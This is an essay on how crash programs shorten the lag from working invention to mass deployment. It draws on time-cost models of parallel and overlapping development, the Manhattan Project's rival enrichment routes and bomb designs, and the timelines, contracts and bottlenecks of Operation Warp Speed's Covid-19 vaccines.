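# How far emergency mobilization shortens the time from invention to mass deployment

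## What is timed: from a working invention to mass use

Emergency mobilization of technology is the use of public money, government orders and legal powers to bring a product into mass use faster than markets or ordinary public purchasing would. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when the Allied governments hurried radar, penicillin, the atomic bomb, cargo ships and tanks to their forces, and from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments did much the same for vaccines, ventilators and masks. Such an effort is called a crash program, in which the government accepts high cost and waste to save time. Policy documents still cite the wartime cases as models for problems as different as artificial intelligence and clean energy, as Gross and Sampat (2020) note in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, a history of the US wartime research agency.

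The lag is the time from a working demonstration of an invention to its mass deployment, and a crash program aims to shorten it. Mass deployment means use on a scale that meets most of the need the program set out to serve. Some of the lag remains even when money and political priority are nearly unlimited, and this part is the residual lag.

### Four dates

Measuring the lag in any particular case takes four dates.

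- Working demonstration: the first time the invention does its job under test. A drug cures infected animals, or a radar set picks up an aircraft.
- Decision to mobilize: the day a government commits money and priority to producing the thing in quantity, as opposed to paying for more study.
- First operational use: the first use in earnest, outside a trial.
- Mass deployment: the point at which supply and use cover most of the need.

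Between an invention's demonstration and the decision to back it, nobody with enough power has committed to it. Near-unlimited resources arrive only with that decision, so the residual lag is the time from then until mass deployment.

The decision to produce an invention can come before its first working demonstration. Physicists first detonated an atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, three weeks before the United States used one on Hiroshima, so counting from that demonstration would put the lag at under a month. The count should start instead from the decision to build the bomb, more than three years earlier. Dating that decision takes some judgment. President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium in 1939. In October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran US wartime research, to proceed. In December 1941 he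 pressed Bush to hurry the physics and build pilot plants. The December instruction comes closest to a commitment to produce, though a date a few months earlier or later is also defensible.

### Where the count begins

The choice of starting date can change the measured time to mass deployment more than anything a government does. Penicillin reached large-scale output in 1944, about sixteen years after Alexander Fleming observed the mold in 1928 but about four years after Oxford researchers showed in 1940 that the purified drug protected infected mice. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which carry genetic instructions for a piece of the virus, were first used decades after the first laboratory work on the method but less than a year after scientists published the virus's gene sequence in January 2020.

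The same problem arises in older industries. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) recorded two intervals for the Burton process, the first commercially successful way to crack heavy oil into gasoline. Standard Oil of Indiana began using it in 1913, 24 years after two English chemists patented cracking under pressure and three years after William Burton, a refinery manager, worked out which part of the crude oil to use.

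Recent technologies can look faster than they were simply because the count starts at a later stage of development. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates how long 31 technologies took to arrive in up to 139 countries. Solar power took 56 years on average and 4G mobile networks took two. But the solar count starts with a laboratory cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, while the 4G count starts with a commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after engineers had finished most of the development work.

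A working demonstration is a defensible start because it is the earliest point at which someone could reasonably have decided to mobilize. But it leaves out earlier research, which can be most of the work. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, held that basic research should be done before a crisis, and his scientists mostly had to work with what they already knew. A short lag measured from the demonstration therefore depends a good deal on research done earlier, without urgency.

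### The stages, and what money does to them

James Phinney Baxter's 1946 history of OSRD, which Gross and Sampat quote, lists the steps that bring a new device into use. They go from research through engineering and field tests to quantity production, then to installation, maintenance, tactics and training. Condensing these steps and adding distribution gives six stages after the working demonstration.

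| Stage | What happens | What extra money speeds up | What still takes its own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering development | A laboratory device becomes one that a factory can make and a user can rely on | Several teams and designs at once | Faults that come to light only after engineers have fixed earlier ones |
| Testing | Trials in animals, in people or in the field | More sites and more subjects | The wait for a result, such as an immune response |
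| Plant construction and tooling | Builders put up the plant and fit it with the machine tools, dies, jigs and fixtures for one product | Overtime, extra contractors, first call on steel | Delivery of special machines that few firms make |
| Production growth | Output climbs from the first units to the full rate | More lines and more shifts | Practice on the line; in biology, the growth of living cells |
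| Distribution | Transport, storage, installation | Vehicles, depots, crews | Gaps in roads, power or cold storage |
| Training of users | Soldiers, doctors or operators learn to use and maintain the product | More instructors and schools | The hours each learner needs, and the growth of trust |

Money speeds up tasks that can be divided or scaled up. Ten hospitals can enroll patients faster than one. The world's first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb, but money shortened that time by paying for bigger reactors. It cannot make a patient's immune system respond faster to a vaccine.

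More money also doesn't help when what it would buy does not exist yet. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. A larger budget could not produce more of them that year, and the Harvard laboratory that worked on radar jamming retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians. In this case skilled people were the binding constraint, the input that limits the speed of the whole at a given moment. They are also a complementary input, something an invention needs in order to be useful, like power, tools or roads. The shortage also affected the battlefield. Military testers without expert help misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from them, so OSRD eventually sent scientists out with the equipment.

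Enos modeled the interval between invention and first sale as the sum of the times that successive activities take, such as raising capital, acquiring a plant, hiring workers and opening markets. If the whole lag is T, a share f of it does not respond to money, and spending makes the rest s times as fast, the new lag is T × (f + (1 − f)/s). For example, if two years of a ten-year lag are fixed, speeding up the rest tenfold leaves a lag of 2.8 years, and speeding it up a hundredfold leaves just under 2.1. Beyond a certain point, extra spending shortens the lag very little, because the two fixed years remain.

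The formula assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Planners can shorten the total time by overlapping stages, and the minimum is then the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

### New inventions and known designs

Some famous feats of mobilization involved no new invention. The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel adapted from a British design, and Soviet factories were already making the T-34 tank when Germany invaded in 1941. Engineers had finished most of the development and testing before the emergency, and the remaining work was to build plants, raise output and get the product to users. Penicillin and the cavity magnetron had to pass through every stage from working invention to mass use, because nobody had made either in quantity. The magnetron was a British device that generated short radio waves with enough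 power for compact radar. For a known design, the count starts at the decision to mobilize, so comparisons of shipyards with vaccine makers have to allow for the different starting points.

The US wartime malaria program allows a comparison of new and existing drugs within a single effort. In 1942 Japan seized Java and cut off nearly all of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD supported research on more than 14,000 possible replacements and tested 80 of them in humans. This work produced chloroquine, which arrived too late to matter during the war but became a very important drug afterward. The troops took atabrine, a German drug already on sale in the United States before the war. Even atabrine took time to deploy, because it needed more testing and soldiers had to be persuaded to take it. They disliked its side effects, which included discolored skin, and researchers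 had to find out whether the cause was impurities in the American version or the drug itself. In 1943 the researchers established that it was safe and effective. General MacArthur in effect ordered his men to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply.

The line between the two groups is not always clear. Gross and Sampat treat natural penicillin as a production problem, not a research problem, because chemists already had the molecule. That is partly fair, but making a substance in bulk for the first time still requires a great deal of invention.

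### Peacetime baselines

Measuring how much time a crash program saves requires a baseline. Enos collected 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography, and found an average of 13.6 years between the earliest conception of the product in roughly its commercial form and its first commercial use. The average is a poor guide because the fluorescent lamp alone took 79 years; the median is eight. Enos chose cases whose dates were easy to find, and nine of the 35 reached first use between 1941 and 1944, so the sample is not purely a peacetime one. More important, the interval he measured ends at first commercial use, well short of mass deployment.

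Weapons give a baseline closer to the wartime cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, tracks the time from the start of a program to "initial operational capability", the point at which some units usually have the system and can operate and maintain it. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 major programs that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, or eleven years. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. These intervals run roughly from the decision to first operational use and leave out the time from there to full deployment. Mature technology helps here as well. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter the United States has flown since the 1970s, went from a fast-track start to full-rate production within five years.

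The mumps vaccine is the usual yardstick for medicine. In 1963 Maurice Hilleman, a vaccine scientist at the drug company Merck, took a throat swab from his sick daughter, and in 1967 Merck licensed a vaccine grown from her virus. Those four years were the shortest vaccine development before Covid-19, according to Nautilus' *Scabs and Failure Springboards for a History-Making Vaccine*. That record depends on counting from the throat swab to the license. Dave Roos, writing for History.com, points out that the search for a mumps vaccine began in earnest during the Second World War, and that laboratory methods from work on polio and measles made the fast development possible. Hilleman gave the experimental vaccine to his younger daughter only in 1966, according to National Geographic (2020), and Conis, in *Vaccine Nation*, writes that it reached the market in 1968 and that millions of American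 children received it within a few years. The lag from the first protected children to mass use is therefore also several years, but it covers a later period. Mumps never had a high-profile immunization campaign, so this timeline shows how fast a capable company moved without an emergency.

Worldwide estimates are much longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after invention, and Fink and colleagues, whose sample included more recent technologies, found an average of 41. These averages include many poor countries, so they are weak evidence of what one rich state can do in an emergency. Nuclear fission is perhaps a more informative case. The United States had a bomb less than four years after Roosevelt's instruction of December 1941, while electricity from fission took more than 20 years to go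 from invention to commercial use, according to *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977). A power station has to run cheaply and safely for decades and a bomb does not, so urgency doesn't explain all of the difference.

### What near-unlimited resources meant

The American effort in the Second World War shows how much a government can spend. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that government consumption and investment rose from 9 percent of US national output at the war's onset to 44 percent in 1945. Aircraft purchases alone peaked at 10 percent of pre-war output, comparable to total US defense spending at the height of the Vietnam War. More than 40 percent of the labor force was in the armed forces or war-related work in fiscal years 1943 to 1945, according to the Independent Institute, a US think tank. Government investment raised the economy's productive capacity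 by as much as 50 percent, according to an estimate in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*.

Not every program could have near-unlimited resources at once, because having them meant getting priority over other programs. Ilzetzki judges that the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war, so extra workers for one program increasingly had to come from another. When OSRD chose firms to develop devices that might go into production, it tried to avoid areas already overloaded with war contracts or short of labor.

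A program can have a large budget without being a crash program. The US defense department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on the 104 weapon programs in GAO's 2026 review, yet a major one still takes about eleven years to reach its first users. Wartime penicillin was a crash program with a much smaller budget. Its large-scale plants cost about $30 million, and private firms paid nearly three-quarters of that. The government's larger contributions were scarce equipment, quick tax write-offs, relief from antitrust scrutiny and a guaranteed buyer.

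## Running stages in parallel and paying before results are known

Governments in a hurry have two main ways to save time. They can overlap the stages of one design, starting to build the factory while engineers are still working on the product. They can also pay for several rival designs at once, in case some fail. Both are forms of parallel development, and both mean paying for work that may turn out to be useless.

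### Overlapping the stages of one design

Suppose a new device needs 18 months of engineering development, 12 months of testing, 18 months to build and equip a plant, 12 months to raise output to the full rate and 6 months of distribution. If the stages run one after another without overlap, the device reaches mass deployment after 66 months.

Now suppose engineers choose the basic production process in month 6 and finish a prototype in month 9. Plant construction can then start in month 6 and testing in month 9. Distribution can begin while output is still climbing, and the last shipments arrive two months after output reaches the full rate.

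| Stage | Length in months | Months, in sequence | Months, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering development | 18 | 0–18 | 0–18 |
| Testing | 12 | 18–30 | 9–21 |
| Plant construction and tooling | 18 | 30–48 | 6–24 |
| Production growth | 12 | 48–60 | 24–36 |
| Distribution | 6 | 60–66 | 32–38 |

The total falls from 66 months to 38, although every stage takes as long as before. The critical path is now six months to choose the process, 18 to build the plant, 12 to raise output and two for the last shipments. The tests end three months before the plant is ready, so a government would save no time by paying to halve their length. But cutting plant construction from 18 months to 12 would reduce the total to 32 months.

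The critical path can change as planners shorten it. If they could spend enough to build the plant overnight, output would reach the full rate in month 18, but distribution would still have to wait for the tests to end in month 21 and would finish in month 27. The longest chain would then be nine months for the prototype, 12 for the tests and six for distribution, and more spending on factories could not shorten it. Planners could finish sooner only by speeding up those steps or by letting people use the product before the tests end, as AI developers do when they release a model and keep testing it.

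Starting the plant in month 6 is at-risk production, because nobody yet knows whether the device works. Waiting until testing ends would bring the total to 53 months, so the early start saves 15 months if the device works. Suppose the plant costs $100 million and the device has a 40% chance of failing its tests. On average, the government then wastes $40 million and saves nine months, so the early start is worth paying for if each month saved is worth more than about $4.4 million. A month can be worth far more than that in a war or a pandemic, which is why governments paid for Covid-19 vaccine doses before the trials had ended.

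This calculation leaves out the cost of changes. Even a successful device may differ from the version the builders planned for in month 6, and they then have to alter a half-finished plant.

### Pursuing several designs at once

If each of n designs has a probability p of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, one design gives a 30 percent chance of success, two give 51 percent, and six give 88 percent. The second design adds 21 percentage points, while the sixth adds only five.

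A sponsor could also try the designs one after another and stop at the first success. The economist F. M. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered ten approaches that each have a 20 percent chance of success and take one period to try. The overall chance of success is 89 percent whether they are tried together or in turn. Trying all ten at once takes one period, while trying them in turn takes about 4.5 periods and 4.5 trials on average. In this example, parallel work more than doubles the cost and cuts the time by more than three-quarters.

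The formula overstates the chance of success when the designs can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that all six designs share a fatal flaw, such as a mistaken theory. If each design still has a 30 percent chance of working overall, it must have a 50 percent chance when the flaw is absent. The chance that at least one of the six works is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^6), or 59 percent instead of the formula's 88 percent, and adding designs can never raise it above 60 percent.

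Projects are likely to share flaws when one organization runs them all. Scherer observed that they tend to follow the approach the organization's leaders favor, as with the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missiles re-entering the atmosphere. Six projects are therefore worth much less if they all pursue versions of one idea.

### How steeply cost rises

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, made the best-known argument for parallel research paths in a 1961 article. Early estimates of how a design will turn out are unreliable, and a prototype costs little compared with full development, so a sponsor can pay for several prototypes and choose among them after testing them. An earlier version, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), recommended this approach when the technical advance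 is large, the best alternative is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviews the 1961 article's example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests have a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and making it work takes another $100 million and 50 months. The averages below follow from these assumptions.

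| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | |
| One prototype only | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $1.25 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | None: cheaper and faster |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.65 million |
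| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.19 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.76 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent. Beyond two, each month saved costs more than the last. Nelson assumed that a month's delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. RAND's researchers concluded more generally that extra paths add little beyond three or four, according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. Even with a hundred prototypes, the aircraft would take 40 months, 20 for the prototype and 20 to finish a good design.

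Scherer added an option that Nelson had not considered, which was to try prototypes one after another. This was the cheapest and slowest option, so saving time does cost money. How much a sponsor should spend to save time depends on the benefits lost while the product is delayed. A weapon that could decide a war therefore justifies many more parallel paths than a slightly better consumer product.

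In Scherer's 1966 model, speed also costs more when the sponsor wants to be nearly certain of success. For a 99 percent chance, running every approach in a single period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods, compared with about 1.4 times as much for a 50 percent chance.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, told Scherer that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer agreed that speeding up a project can save money if it is dragging on, because its overheads keep mounting, but not if it is already moving fast.

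Much of this work consists of models with assumed probabilities. The real trade-off between time and cost is very hard to measure, because nobody can run the same development project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, came closer by studying 29 actual product innovations. They examined what determines how sharply cost rises as development time shrinks, and how far firms overlapped the stages. But their calculation of how fast the projects should have gone depends on managers' estimates being correct, and a manager who has run a project once can only guess what finishing a year earlier would have cost.

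*Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects to set up manufacturing plants abroad with US technology, also found that faster projects cost more. Saving time raised costs more in large projects and in those using technology that nobody had yet commercialized. A crash program for a new invention usually has both features, so speeding it up probably raises its cost steeply, although commercial plants are only a rough guide to wartime ones.

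### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb, overlapped its stages and pursued rival designs at the same time. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Berlin just before Christmas 1938. The US government first funded fission research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) later awarded roughly 100 contracts for fission research before the Manhattan Project took over, according to Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*.

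A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and the rest is almost all uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in mass of less than 2 percent. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and it can then be separated chemically, but in 1942 chemists had made only microscopic amounts. The costs in the table come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and are in the dollars of the time.

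| Route | How it works | Cost to the end of 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily | $512 million | The plant began production in January 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | $478 million | It carried out the last step of enrichment |
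| Thermal diffusion | A liquid uranium compound sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter atoms gather near the hot wall | $16 million | Officials rejected it in 1940 and returned to it in 1944 |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws the heavier atoms outward | Not listed separately | Officials cancelled it in November 1942 |
| Plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington | Reactors make plutonium, and chemical plants extract it | $390 million | They produced plutonium for the bombs |
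| Heavy water plants | They supply an alternative to graphite for slowing neutrons in a reactor | $27 million | They served as insurance in case graphite failed |

The whole project cost $1.89 billion by this count, and the two largest enrichment plants accounted for about half of it. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent. Scherer notes that in May 1942 officials had expected each route to cost about $100 million. The three most expensive routes cost roughly four to five times that.

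That month the scientists in charge recommended advancing four methods to pilot plants and full production planning, because they could not tell which was best. Conant argued that all the methods looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Dropping some early could mean, in his words, "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

Earlier predictions support him. In 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method, thermal diffusion and plutonium. A program that followed this advice would have depended on a plant that produced nothing until 1945. In December 1941 American scientists ranked the centrifuge among the best options. Within a year vibration had repeatedly caused Westinghouse's model to fail, and officials dropped the centrifuge.

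### Building plants before the science was settled

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the bomb project in September 1942, asked the Chicago scientists that October how accurate their estimate of the material needed for one bomb was. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

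In November 1942 the Manhattan Project's leaders decided to take gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium reactor to full scale without pilot plants. On December 1, the day before the Chicago reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, project director Leslie Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building for plutonium. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28.

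In their haste, engineers froze designs before the research was finished, knowing that later findings would force changes. Gosling blames the lack of pilot plants for repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting when the production plants started up. By the spring of 1944 no enrichment method was working well enough, and the project had missed its original delivery dates.

One of the bomb designs also failed. Los Alamos gave priority to a gun that fired one piece of bomb material into another, and expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, assigned a small group to a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator.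 In a gun, the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had given up on the plutonium gun.

As Lenfle sums it up, the project had a material without a bomb design and a bomb design without enough of a workable material. A route to a bomb needs both, so its chance of success is the product of two chances, and a single failure could have wasted the entire investment in Hanford. The backup design, implosion, prevented this. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around it within two weeks, and his scientists could build on a year of earlier work.

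The project solved the enrichment problem differently, by combining methods. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, which had been rejected in 1940, to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of a navy experimental plant. By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle argues that economists had wrongly treated parallel paths as a race with one winner, and that managers can also combine paths or add new ones midway. The formula for the probability of at least one success leaves out this possibility, because a method that does only part of the job is counted as a failure.

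The case for parallel development in this project is strong, but the evidence comes from one program, and nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. Both bomb designs worked, so either material alone would have given the United States a bomb, but nobody could have known in 1942 which would be ready first.

### What overlap could not shorten

Scientists tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico in mid-July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9, about 80 months after the discovery of fission. The first 36 of those months passed before the United States entered the war, when research money was scarce, and another 12 passed before Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Near-unlimited money and deliberately overlapping stages could not remove the remaining 31 months.

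Producing enough material took most of that time. In 1940 a single laboratory machine for electromagnetic separation would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Builders needed many months to put up an enormous plant, and operators then had to make it run reliably. The gaseous diffusion plant began production 25 months after Roosevelt's approval, partly because engineers struggled to make a corrosion-resistant barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Extra money in 1943 could have bought more equipment, but not the knowledge of how to make it work properly.

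The supply of uranium-235 clearly determined when the Hiroshima bomb was ready. By July 1944 Los Alamos had only engineering questions left on the uranium gun, but the bomb took another year because the plants had not made enough material.

Some of the delay with plutonium came from the order in which facts became available. Nobody could measure the behavior of reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some, so Los Alamos could not discover the flaw in the gun design before April 1944. Implosion then posed a new problem, because the plutonium core had to collapse with near-perfect symmetry. Los Alamos worked on each part of the problem with several overlapping methods and still did not settle the design until about the end of February 1945. The test followed four and a half months later.

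In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 and that an earlier date was unlikely. The test came about two weeks after that period ended.

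## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 to 2021

Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine program, overlapped the stages of developing and making each vaccine and backed several vaccines at once. The departments of health and defense announced it on May 15, 2020. They aimed for 300 million doses, with the first doses available by January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). By September 2021 they had committed at least $29.8 billion, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022).

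### From gene sequence to general use

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's gene sequence | 0 |
| March 16 | Moderna, a US biotechnology company, begins phase 1 | 65 |
| May 15 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin phase 3 | 198 |
| November 9 | Pfizer reports that its vaccine works | 303 |
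| December 11 | Pfizer receives emergency authorization | 335 |
| December 18 | Moderna receives emergency authorization | 342 |
| February 27, 2021 | Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, receives emergency authorization | 413 |
| April 19, 2021 | All US adults become eligible for vaccination | 464 |

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. In phase 1 they usually give it to fewer than 100 healthy volunteers to check its safety. In phase 2 they study side effects and early signs of effectiveness in dozens or hundreds of people. In phase 3 they typically compare it with a placebo in thousands of people to see whether it prevents the disease.

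An emergency use authorization allows people to use an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, can issue one if it has reason to believe that the product may be effective and its benefits outweigh its risks. For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA also asked for clear and compelling results from at least one phase 3 trial. It fully licensed Pfizer's vaccine on August 23, 2021, so the emergency route brought that vaccine into use about eight months earlier.

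Officials committed the money when they had only early data on whether any candidate vaccine worked, so the count should start from the decision to mobilize, as with the atomic bomb. All adults became eligible for vaccination about 11 months after that decision, which came on May 15, 2020. An earlier starting date is also defensible, because the health department had already funded work at Janssen, Moderna and the French company Sanofi in March and April.

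### Choosing the candidates

Officials cut a list of about 100 candidates to 14, then to eight, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall*. They eventually announced support for six. A candidate needed promising data from animals or early human trials and had to be able to start phase 3 between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Two of the three criteria set deadlines, so a better vaccine that would arrive a year later could not be selected.

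The six vaccines used three technologies, or platforms, that companies can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic code or protein in the vaccine. mRNA vaccines carry instructions that make the body's cells produce a viral protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. Only the protein platform had already produced vaccines licensed in the United States.

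The simple formula for parallel paths does not account for the risk that one flaw could make every candidate fail. Using several vaccine platforms reduced that risk, but all six candidates trained the immune system to recognize the same target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. If immunity to the spike had not protected people, all six would probably have failed.

### Who carried the financial risk

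The table lists each company's first production contract, which in every case was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Platform | Government support before authorization | First contract | US status in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech of Germany | mRNA | None; a purchase contract only | $1.95 billion | Licensed |
| Moderna | mRNA | Development money and milestone payments | $1.2 billion | Emergency authorization |
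| Janssen | Viral vector | Development money and milestone payments | $1.0 billion | Emergency authorization |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford University | Viral vector | Development money and milestone payments | $1.2 billion | No authorization |
| Novavax | Protein | Development money and milestone payments | $1.6 billion | No authorization |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | Development money and milestone payments | $1.8 billion | No authorization |

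Pfizer's chief business officer told Congress that the company refused government development money because it wanted to move as quickly as possible. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose, but only after authorization and as doses arrived, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Pfizer therefore risked its own money on development but had a buyer if the vaccine worked.

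For the other five, the government also took on much of the risk of failure. It gave Moderna $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August it agreed to pay $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if Moderna had an authorization by the end of January 2021, and it made payments as Moderna met milestones. Janssen's agreement entitled the company to full payment for finished but undelivered doses if it dropped the vaccine for certain agreed reasons. The government could limit its losses by ending any of these agreements.

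The first doses cost more than their contract prices once development money is included. NPR counts $955 million in development awards to Moderna. Spread over its first 100 million doses and added to the price with the bonus, that comes to about $25 a dose, compared with $19.50 for Pfizer's. In return, the five funded companies let officials into their factories, so the government learned more about what was happening. Pfizer's contract gave officials no right of access.

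### What the program compressed

The trials saved the most time by shortening the gaps between phases. One company told GAO that its review of phase 2 data before starting phase 3, which normally takes about six months, took three weeks. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before phase 1 had ended. This was possible because useful early results on safety and antibodies arrive long before researchers finish following the phase 1 volunteers. All six companies still collected those results from a small group before moving to thousands of people.

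At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies at the same time or relied on data from other vaccines made with the same platform. One company had data from more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies. Another saved time in its trials by not looking for the smallest effective dose, recognizing that it might be giving people more than they needed. Larger doses use more material, so this may have reduced the number of people the company could supply.

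Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, because each phase costs more than the last. Government money and guaranteed purchases largely removed that wait. Defense officials also told GAO that regular access to senior leaders cut months from the time it usually takes to award contracts.

Factories started production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. NPR reports that Operation Warp Speed helped 23 factories. Pfizer initially needed 110 days to make a batch, so if it had waited for authorization on December 11, 2020, to start production, its first commercial doses would have been ready around the end of March 2021, even with a finished and fully staffed factory. Starting early therefore saved more than three months on the first doses, and longer where a company also had to equip a plant.

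### What kept its own pace

Even with federal help in finding trial sites and participants, Moderna needed almost three months to enroll about 30,000 volunteers, partly because it slowed enrollment to recruit more people from minority groups.

The trials then had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Vaccine efficacy is the reduction in disease among vaccinated people, or 1 − (rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group). Pfizer's trial had groups of about equal size, with 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Suppose a trial needs about 160 cases and has 22,000 people taking the placebo, of whom 0.3 percent fall ill each month. If the vaccine is highly effective, nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group, at 66 a month, and the trial takes about two and a half months. If the virus spreads a tenth as fast,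 the trial takes two years.

Funding more volunteers, or trial sites where the virus is spreading quickly, can shorten the wait for enough infections to show whether a vaccine works. Oxford's researchers added volunteers in Brazil as infections fell in Britain in the summer of 2020. The surge in American infections that autumn brought the US results sooner, but it also killed many people.

Emergency mobilization could shorten safety follow-up but not eliminate it. The FDA usually wants at least six months of data after the last dose, but for emergency authorization it accepted a median of two months, since most side effects appear within six weeks. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart, so of the 137 days between the start of phase 3 and authorization, about 81 went to dosing and follow-up, which more trial sites would not have shortened.

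Moving a manufacturing process to another plant was also slow. The second plant has to make the same product with different equipment and staff, and then prove that its batches are consistent. Paul Mango, a senior health official, told NPR that some equipment arrived broken and that workers sometimes connected pipes in the wrong direction.

Supplies were short throughout. Staff at one factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. Few plants had spare capacity to fill and seal vials, and a fire at one US supplier delayed a raw material by 4 to 10 weeks. The government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to give vaccine makers priority. Priority only redistributes scarce material, and by March 2021 it was beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu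 vaccine.

### Promised and delivered doses

On the day the program began, Moncef Slaoui, the former drug executive who led its scientific work, said he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, but the contracts set much lower targets.

| Date | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 55 million: 40 million from Pfizer and 15 million from Moderna | 16 million from Pfizer |
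| End of January 2021 | On the way to 200 million by the end of March | 63.7 million from both companies |
| End of March 2021 | 200 million from Pfizer and Moderna | 226 million, including Janssen's |
| Mid-July 2021 | 300 million from Pfizer by the end of the month | 300 million from Pfizer |

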